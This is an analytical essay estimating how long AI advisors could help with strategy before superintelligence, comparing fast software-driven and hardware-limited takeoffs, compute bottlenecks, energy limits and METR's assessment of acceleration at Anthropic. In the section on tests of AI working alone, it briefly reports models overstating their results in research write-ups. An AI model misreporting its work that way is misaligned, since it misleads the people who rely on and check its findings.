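| B, if reached at automation | 6 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| C, if reached a year after automation | −6 months | 5 months | 0 months |

Every column except the first combines dates from different forecasters, so the table shows what the assumptions imply, not how likely they are. The "Fast" column probably overstates the window because it counts 17 months from the superhuman researcher expected in 2027, whereas Davidson and Houlden start from AI that is weaker at research.

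The window from threshold A is the easiest to estimate because it has already opened. Its length now depends only on when superintelligence arrives, so estimating it no longer requires subtracting one forecast from another that is linked to it. It also can't be negative, unless mid-2026 is the wrong date for A by a wide margin. Even in the very fast scenario, people have a year and a half with AI forecasts about as good as the best human ones, though five months of that had passed by December 2026. In the third scenario, only 12 of the 78 months come after automation.

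For threshold B, the assumption in the table is that society can do a hundred times as much strategic research once AI can do all of an AI company's research. There would be enough AI labour for this, since thirty times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, are worth about 230 times the original workforce, allowing for duplicated effort as Davidson and Houlden do (30^0.6 × 30). But strategic research would increase a hundredfold only if AI is about as good at strategy as at AI research, and if somebody pays for it to do strategy. In the middle of a takeoff, an AI company would earn more by using its AI to develop the next model. According to Wiblin's summary of the Cotra interview, AI companies say they will redirect AI labour to safety and security at this stage, but none has committed to a particular share.

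The window from B could therefore easily be negative. In the very fast scenario, superintelligence would already have arrived if strategic research still needed human judgment seven months after automation. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's guess of 2031 for B would make the window about minus three years in the very fast scenario and about minus a year and a half in the fast one. But that guess covers all possible futures, and a world that automates AI research in 2027 would probably reach B sooner than average. If B came at the start of 2027, the early end of their range, the window would be 12 months in the very fast scenario and 29 in the fast one.

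Lifland's December odds give some sense of how likely the shorter windows are. If takeoff lasts less than three years, they imply an even chance that it lasts less than one. He measures takeoff from the automated coder, which comes before full research automation, so the time left after full automation is shorter. If B arrives no earlier than the automated coder, a fast takeoff therefore leaves at best an even chance of more than a year of greatly expanded strategic research.

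There is no forecast for threshold C, and the one-year lag in the table is only an illustration. The window is negative if AI becomes superintelligent before it becomes reliable on questions nobody can check. In a software-driven takeoff, AI could go from automated research to superintelligence within months. In the very fast scenario, AI would have to reach threshold C by the end of 2026 for people to have even one year of advice at that level.

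## The window if hardware and experiments hold progress back

AI researchers find out what works mainly by running experiments, which need chips and take time. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers, they could propose a million improvements in a day, but the company couldn't test most of them. Progress might then speed up by much less than the increase in researchers, which would give AI advisors longer to help.

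Experiments already take up most of the computing power that AI companies use for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models it released. Nearly all the rest went into experiments. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, so they compete with their own experiments for computing power.

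Training a new leading model takes about three months, which limits how quickly a company can turn discoveries into better AI researchers. But Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms could shorten training.

Some discoveries may also be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

*capability = min(A, T) × T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving *A* further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Computing power limits real algorithms less strictly than this, but there is evidence that many improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones.

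### How scarce chips can cap the speed-up

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become 10% more expensive relative to chips. σ is 2 if companies respond by using 20% more chips per researcher, and 0.5 if they use only 5% more. When σ is below 1, the amount of one input limits how far output can rise by adding more of the other.

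A standard formula for the pace of software progress, with both inputs equally important at the start, is

*pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ*

Compute, labour and pace all start at 1. If σ is 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, ρ is about −0.43. If labour then grows a hundredfold and compute stays at 1, labour^ρ falls to 0.14. The average of 1 and 0.14 is 0.57, and raising that to the power 1/ρ gives a pace of 3.7. As labour grows without limit, the pace approaches 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is about 5.

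| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 | 30 | no ceiling |

Davidson and Houlden's model of a fast takeoff assumes that σ is 1, so it puts no ceiling on the pace of progress. Davidson examines that assumption in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and reports that economists' estimates of σ for other industries imply ceilings between 2 and 100. Even if progress reached such a ceiling, it would later slow because new ideas get harder to find.

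### What the data show

Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ for AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of chips and staff as prices changed between 2014 and 2024, and got two contradictory answers.

The first model counts raw computing power, which became far cheaper relative to wages, so the companies spent a larger share of their money on it. This gives a σ of 2.58. If that is right, AI labour can easily make up for a shortage of chips. The second model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Each of these experiments became more expensive because the AI models grew faster than chips got cheaper, but the companies kept paying for them. This gives a σ of about zero, in which case more researchers would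 be useless without more large experiments.

The data can't settle which model is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, which fixes the number of large experiments a company could run. Calculating the price of chips another way lowers their first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, though not clearly so. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

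Compute can matter a great deal even if σ is exactly 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. If that share reflects compute's contribution, research labour contributes only a third, and the returns to software research (r) fall to a third of the usual estimates. All of Ho and Whitfill's own estimates of r then drop below 1, so progress would gradually slow after automation. Forethought cut its estimate by only a quarter for the same reason, from 4 to 3. A two-thirds cut would have left about 1.3. Forethought's remaining steps, which lower the estimate by about 43% and then subtract 0.5, would then have given an r of about 0.25 instead of 1.2.

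A software-driven takeoff is uncertain even without a shortage of experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the chips that run AI researchers but not those used for experiments and training. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks and becomes more efficient to run, both quickly enough. The first condition looks easier to meet. For the second, each doubling of research effort must at least double AI's efficiency, and it raised efficiency about 2.1 times. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, which Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. Adding experiments to the model could only make acceleration harder.

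Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, raised research productivity by 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9%, based on a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, which was probably too high. They think the figure has been rising. They published this estimate in September 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic.

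### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments, and software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. Research labor and the number of experiments then both grow during a takeoff, which raises the limit on progress.

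A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the scale of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, because at that value extra researchers couldn't have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, since the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period.

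He also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research, because they come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas a takeoff could change it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of having more workers, while a takeoff would bring smarter and faster ones. Eight AI researchers guessed that if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee, progress would be about six times faster. AI labour could also go into ways of doing research that need less computing power, such as planning experiments better, stopping bad ones early or learning from small ones, and only one of these has to work well.

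Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He thinks the ceiling would then make little difference early in a takeoff, but judging by the table, it could matter fairly soon. With a thousand times as much labour, progress is 10 times faster at the bottom of his range and 32 times faster at the top. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

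### A takeoff through the whole economy

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue that AI will take over much of the ordinary work in the economy before it can fully replace researchers. Research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. AI companies therefore have more to gain from automating ordinary jobs than from automating research.

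They also think research jobs are harder to automate than they look. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. The other eight involve handling samples, using equipment or directing long studies. This is weak evidence about AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers, and METR has since found that AI is already speeding it up. Their argument about experiments is stronger because it applies no matter how good AI becomes at the rest of the job.

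If they are right, AI will put many people out of work and change public opinion before it transforms science. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) makes a more general argument for gradual change. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. Businesses will pay for it, and it will spread through the economy. By the time the stronger AI arrives, the world will have had weaker AI for years, including AI that can give advice. This argument could fail if usefulness jumps suddenly or if companies keep their best models to themselves.

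Sceptics of a fast takeoff give much later dates than people who expect one. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all work people can do remotely. If the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would match the world's wages for such work in about eight years, but he expected growth to slow. He gave only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster within a decade without a large increase in chips. By November 2026, his median for full automation had moved from about 2045 to 2040.

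*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports even later dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel forecast when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates depend on the hardest occupation to automate, so AI could automate its own research years earlier. The panel answered in April and May, before that autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics and METR's report, so its members might give earlier dates now.

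### Designing better chips and building more of them

If software alone can't keep progress accelerating, AI could still help companies get more computing power. Davidson and colleagues describe two slower feedback loops. In the first, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them, and the new chips then run more capable AI. Factories can start producing a new design within weeks, but they would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. In the second, AI and robots build more chip factories, as well as the mines and power stations that supply them. A new factory takes years to build, though AI might eventually shorten the construction time.

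These loops are slower than the software loop but more likely to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues estimate the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip design together, and 90% when chip production is also included. These estimates exclude obstacles such as regulation and war.

In the gradual scenario, progress needs all three loops and starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. It speeds up as the economy builds more robots and factories, and eventually effective compute doubles every few months or faster. In another scenario, software quickly improves by about three orders of magnitude and then stalls. People would then have years with AI much more capable than human researchers while industry caught up.

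Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy combined software, better chips and rising spending in one model. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed possible. In a simple version of the model, where people did all the work, going from 20% to all tasks took eight years. More realistic limits on investment raised this to 12 years, and help from AI then cut it to five. When he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the median was about three years, with an 80% range from 10 months to 12.5 years. The model did not include delays in putting AI to use.

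The simple version assumed that effective compute would grow about threefold a year on average, but it has recently grown more than tenfold a year. At that rate, even a 10,000-fold increase would take only four years without help from AI. The report's median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, but many forecasters now expect it much sooner. Davidson's later work focuses on software, partly because the software feedback loop has the shortest delays.

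### Limits on power and chips

The supply of computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that this growth could continue until 2030, but considers a shortage of chips or energy one of the most likely reasons for it to slow.

The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* expected about 1,000. The agency attributed the limits on growth to slow grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory into a working unit.

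Money can't remove these limits quickly. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), five technology companies now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production, but the IEA's central forecast for 2030 has barely changed since 2025. Projects have to wait for gas turbines, transformers and new transmission lines, among other things. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, though these include wind farms, solar plants and batteries as well as data centres.

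The agency expects the electricity used by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year. For computing power to keep growing 3.3-fold a year on that supply, chips would have to do about 2.6 times as much computing per unit of electricity each year as the year before. If they improved by about 50% a year instead, computing power would grow 1.9-fold a year, doubling about half as often as it has recently. Either computing power will grow more slowly, or the agency's forecast is too low.

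### What this means for the three thresholds

A rough estimate of the window can define superintelligence as in the fast takeoff case, as six years' worth of progress at recent rates beyond full research automation. Half of that progress normally comes from software and half from chips. The estimate assumes that automation makes software progress five times faster, which is the ceiling when σ is 0.7. It also assumes that neither more AI labour nor better software can raise the ceiling, and that the supply of chips keeps growing at its recent rate.

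The speed-up then wears off, because researchers use up easy discoveries faster than new chips can compensate. With Forethought's estimates of how fast software has been improving and how quickly ideas get harder to find, the speed-up after *t* years is

*speed-up = 1 / (1 − 0.8 × 2^(−t))*

In this scenario, software progress is five times faster at first, 1.7 times faster after a year and 1.25 times faster after two. Six years of progress takes 58 months, compared with 17 in the fast takeoff. Raising the initial speed-up to 30 times would shorten this only to 43 months. The length of takeoff depends much more on whether better software can keep raising the ceiling. Davidson expects that it can, arguing that experiments will come to need less compute.

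If the supply of chips grows at half its recent rate, the same progress takes 105 months. The table uses three scenarios:

- Early but slow: AI automates research at the end of 2027, and superintelligence follows in late 2032.
- Late and slow: automation comes at the start of 2032, as in METR's simpler model, and superintelligence in late 2036.
- Scarce chips: automation also comes at the start of 2032, but superintelligence doesn't arrive until late 2040.

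| Opening threshold | Early but slow | Late and slow | Scarce chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reached in mid-2026 | 76 months | 124 months | 171 months |
| B, if reached at automation | 58 months | 58 months | 105 months |
| B, if reached two years after automation | 34 months | 34 months | 81 months |
| C, if reached a year after automation | 46 months | 46 months | 93 months |
| C, if it needs five more years of progress | 12 months | 12 months | 23 months |

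The window from threshold A lengthens the most because it is already open. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, it will last more than 20 years.

Threshold B could come later in a slow takeoff because society needs chips to run the AI that does strategic research. This AI labour might still be cheap, because at a σ of 0.7 a company with a thousand times its original research labour could lend out nine-tenths of it and slow down by only about 17%. But the company might prefer to use those chips for experiments, and other businesses will also bid for them. If society reached B at the start of 2031, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guessed, the window would last 22 months in the first scenario, 70 in the second and 117 in the third.

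For threshold C, the length of the window depends largely on what causes the delay. If people mainly need time to test AI advice and learn when to trust it, a slow takeoff gives them that time. But if AI itself has to improve, slower progress also delays good advice. In the fast takeoff, AI makes about five years of progress during a one-year lag, which leaves a window of five months. In the "early but slow" scenario, the same progress takes almost four years and leaves a window of 12 months. That window is 2.4 times as long as in the fast takeoff, although the takeoff itself is 3.4 times as long.

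These windows could also end sooner than the table suggests. The table leaves out the chip feedback loops, which could make progress much faster in the last years of a gradual takeoff than in the first. And even if progress is gradual, a project that keeps its methods secret could gain a decisive advantage before anyone builds superintelligence.

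## Signs of which kind of takeoff is under way

A software-driven takeoff might leave people a few months of greatly expanded strategic research, while a hardware-limited one might leave them several years. Four measurements could help to show early on which kind is under way:

| Measurement | If software drives takeoff | If hardware limits progress |
|---|---|---|
| Capability per unit of computing power | Grows faster and faster | Speeds up at first, then slows |
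| Share of research that AI does without people | Rises, and progress keeps speeding up | Rises, but progress speeds up less and less |
| Gain from more research labour on the same chips | Stays large | Shrinks as labour grows |
| Gap between internal and released models | Widens even if release delays stay the same | Widens mainly if companies delay releases |

The share of research that AI does is the least useful sign for telling a fast takeoff from a gradual one, because it rises in both. Epoch AI has started to track this share with a list of more than 60 research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

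### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI.

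METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that most of the index's tasks have clear answers, so it's unclear how far the result applies to messier work.

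Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The redacted material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would be especially useful for telling the two kinds of takeoff apart. On bottlenecks, METR could say publicly only that it saw no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

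Internal models make it hard to maintain that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could argue this. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump fits the data well if progress also became 1.63 times as fast afterwards.

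The same graph gives a rough idea of the gap between internal and released models. Two internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points differently from public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. That is far smaller than the gap Mills's sources described in November. But dprkay thinks each internal model and its public counterpart are versions of the same underlying model, so the comparison can't show how far ahead a model with no public version might be.

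### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may be the same boost that OpenAI got a year earlier from reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced these models, and coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes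 faster progress to reasoning models, on three of the four measures it examined.

If nostalgebraist is right, METR has measured a one-off gain from a new training method, and the doubled pace is weak evidence for either kind of takeoff. METR's 80% deserves more weight because METR has seen data that nostalgebraist hasn't, but outsiders can't check the reasons for it. Anthropic's trend should steepen again if AI keeps speeding up research, but hold steady at the new pace if the change was a one-off.

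Cotra argues that if AI did cause most of the acceleration, it must be speeding up researchers much more than twofold. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace means improving algorithms perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. The speed-up then has to keep rising, because researchers are using up the easy ideas faster. Cotra roughly estimates that the current speed-up is tenfold.

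Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Research output also doesn't necessarily grow as much as code output. By Kwa's reasoning, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, producing eight times as much code makes the researcher only about 2.8 times as productive.

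### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects two years of progress in one year, measured by the pace before AI contributed much. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

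On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with earlier versions. In October, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before.

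Anthropic has a good reason to count expectations, because a benchmark score measures a finished model, and by the time scores rise faster, the research behind the improvement is already over. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below twofold, but METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

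The declaration adds less to METR's evidence than it seems to. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The day before the filing, it said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold and seemed far from being able to replace all of the company's researchers. Google's assessment is also more cautious. According to FutureSearch, the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's thresholds for AI research as not reached.

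### Tests of AI working alone

AI looked less capable as a researcher in Epoch AI's October 2026 test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

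Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they had already been exposed to the human method. Because of that exposure, their results can't measure how much AI had improved at inventing methods.

In July, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that benchmarks for AI research miss this kind of failure because they mostly use narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and authors may prefer answers that resemble their own.

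These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because AI can speed up a human team a lot before it can replace the team. At Anthropic, AI does much of the work, but people choose the questions and can abandon a bad idea after an hour. An agent working alone may pursue the same idea for six days.

The findings are strong evidence that research is speeding up under human direction, and much weaker evidence that it would keep speeding up without people. They are also discouraging for threshold B. Strategic research is more like the open-ended questions Kirgis and colleagues used than like well-specified tasks, and an advisor that overstates its results makes more work for the people who check them.

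### What later measurements could show

Davidson divides the software feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's findings show that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. They also rule out the strictest bottleneck theories, in which extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips, but not a bottleneck that appears later, which he always considered more plausible.

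The formula for chip bottlenecks shows why a doubled pace of AI progress isn't enough to tell which kind of takeoff is under way. The table gives the new overall pace relative to the old one. It assumes that chips keep growing at their usual rate and, as Forethought does, that software normally provides half of AI progress. A lower σ means labour substitutes less well for chips.

| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
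|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 | 5.6 | 16 |

With ten times the labour, which is Cotra's estimate for Anthropic today, all three results fall well within METR's 95% interval. With a hundred times the labour, a measurement as imprecise as METR's would clearly separate 2.4 from 5.5, but the middle value would still be hard to tell from either. These figures would be lower if they accounted for ideas getting harder to find, and higher if they accounted for experiments needing less compute as algorithms improve.

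The measurement to watch is therefore how much the pace rises during the next tenfold increase in labour. Labour would have to double about three times to go from the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report to 100 times. If each doubling took three months, it would reach that level in the summer of 2027. Benchmark scores would take longer to reflect the change, and METR's current estimate needed about a year of scores. If AI automates research in mid-2027, as in the "very fast" scenario, the measurement would come too late to warn of it.

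After automation, the time software takes to double in quality would become the clearest sign. Suppose the first doubling takes 11.4 days, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, and the returns to software research (r) stay constant. Eight doublings would take about two months if r is 2.4 and five months if it is 0.6, so these cases would soon look different. Cases with r at 1.2 and 0.9 would be easy to confuse, because eight doublings would take 81 and 99 days, but the difference would matter little at first.

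Occasional outside reviews would be too slow to show which kind of takeoff is under way. METR published its assessment 12 weeks after starting work. In the "very fast" scenario, a review that started on the day of automation and took as long would use up almost half of the six months before superintelligence. Benchmarks may also become less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in METR's tests of public models, the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

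An AI company could get an earlier answer by giving some research teams ten times as much AI labour as others, with the same number of chips for experiments, and comparing what they discover. This experiment could take just weeks, without waiting for the next model, but it might miss improvements that work only in very large training runs.

Outsiders can see revenue more easily than experiments, but its growth can be a misleading sign of acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic's share grows, even if neither company speeds up.

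A slowdown could be misleading too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If companies did so, capability would grow more slowly, much as it would in a chip shortage. A government that mistook this for a hardware limit might expect years of gradual progress, even though the companies could speed up again at any time.

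## How much a window of a given length is worth

How much people could get done in a window depends on the speed of takeoff as well as the window's length. In one month of a fast takeoff, AI advisors might produce more analysis than human experts could in decades, but a parliament would still meet on only about twenty days. In a gradual takeoff, AI labour would grow more slowly, but there would be more time for trials, elections and treaties.

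### Calendar time and AI labour

Suppose one window lasts a year, roughly what a fast takeoff might leave after AI takes over AI research, and another lasts six years, as a gradual takeoff might allow. Both start with the same amount of AI labour and close once it has doubled 12 times. AI labour therefore doubles every month in the short window and every six months in the long one. If it doubles every *d* years, the total over *t* years is

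*total AI labour = (d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)*

One unit is a year of work by the whole AI workforce that existed at the start.

| AI labour available | One-year window | Six-year window |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year | 492 | 2 |
| In the whole window | 492 | 2,954 |
| At least three months before the end | 61 | 2,088 |
| At least six months before the end | 8 | 1,477 |
| At least a year before the end | 0 | 738 |

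In the first year, the fast takeoff supplies more than 200 times as much AI labour as the gradual one. Over the whole window, though, the gradual takeoff supplies six times as much as the fast one, because AI spends six times as long at each level of capability.

The long window has an even bigger advantage when people need time to act on the advice. Half of the AI labour in the short window comes in its last month. A government that takes six months to act could use only 8 units of labour from the short window but 1,477 from the long one, or nearly 200 times as many.

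These numbers are invented, and the gradual takeoff could lose some of its advantage if someone gained decisive power at a lower level of capability, or if companies had too few chips to spare any for advice.

At least one AI company already uses more AI labour than human labour. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. If the ratio kept growing at that rate, it would pass 100 in spring 2027.

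Even then, OpenAI wouldn't necessarily be doing a hundred times as much useful research, let alone strategic research, because the measure counts hours, not results. People at the company still set priorities and judge the findings, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents produce. People had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

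### A century of progress in a decade

A thought experiment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how scarce human time could become. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of progress, starting in 1925, taking place in ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War takes about seven months. Governments then have less than eight months to create the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the group that became the European Union. The Cuban missile crisis lasts little more than a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been "filled with far more risks".

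If everything sped up equally, though, history would take the same course in less time, because diplomats would also think ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second version, in which the century has its normal length and all its inventions, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is closer to what they expect from AI, which would speed up technology much more than it speeds up people.

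*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI does as much research as people do. In the paper's model, that would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort over the ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, which is far too slow. But in the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. Under the model, that would produce more than three centuries' worth of progress.

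The model leaves out experiments and equipment, so the paper allows for them by requiring ten times as much extra research effort. That may not be enough, because if a shortage of experiments caps progress, as a chip shortage might in AI research, extra thinking won't raise the cap. The paper argues that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance enough to make up for slow fields such as drug development. Even if that is true of the average, a government facing a new disease still needs progress in medicine.

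The conservative scenario doesn't include a software-driven takeoff, so institutions could also struggle to keep up with a gradual takeoff. If technology advanced at ten times the normal pace, a six-year window would contain sixty years' worth of change.

### What AI labour can and can't shorten

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) asks what would limit science if AI did nearly all computer-based research better and more cheaply than people. He works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where much of the research depends on physical experiments. In one of his examples, AI agents propose 10,000 materials that might survive an extreme environment, and simulations narrow these to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make but has instrument time to test only two. A thousand times as many AI agents could improve the choice of materials but couldn't add instrument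 time.

AI could also help people choose and check its own proposals, which might remove some of these delays. DeBardeleben accepts this, but argues that reasoning can't replace a measurement that nobody has made. Nor can it supply public legitimacy, or someone to hold responsible for a decision. These limits apply to advice as well as science:

| Task | What AI labour shortens | What still takes calendar time |
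|---|---|---|
| Policy analysis | Searching, modelling and drafting | Officials deciding what to believe |
| Software security | Finding flaws and writing fixes | Organisations testing and installing the fixes |
| Legislation | Drafting bills and estimating their effects | Hearings, votes and elections |
| Treaties | Finding terms that suit both sides | Negotiation, ratification and inspection |
| Trust in AI advice | Making many forecasts at once | Waiting for the outcomes |
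| Defences against engineered diseases | Designing vaccines and sensors | Human trials, manufacturing and installation |

Suppose a treaty takes two years of analysis and drafting, then 18 months of negotiation and ratification. AI that does the analysis and drafting a hundred times faster finishes them in about a week. The treaty still takes more than 18 months, so it fits into a six-year window but not a one-year one. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than a week.

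AI might shorten the negotiations too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could exchange secrets, agree on terms and then forget what they had learned. But they warn that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence wouldn't necessarily make this much faster.

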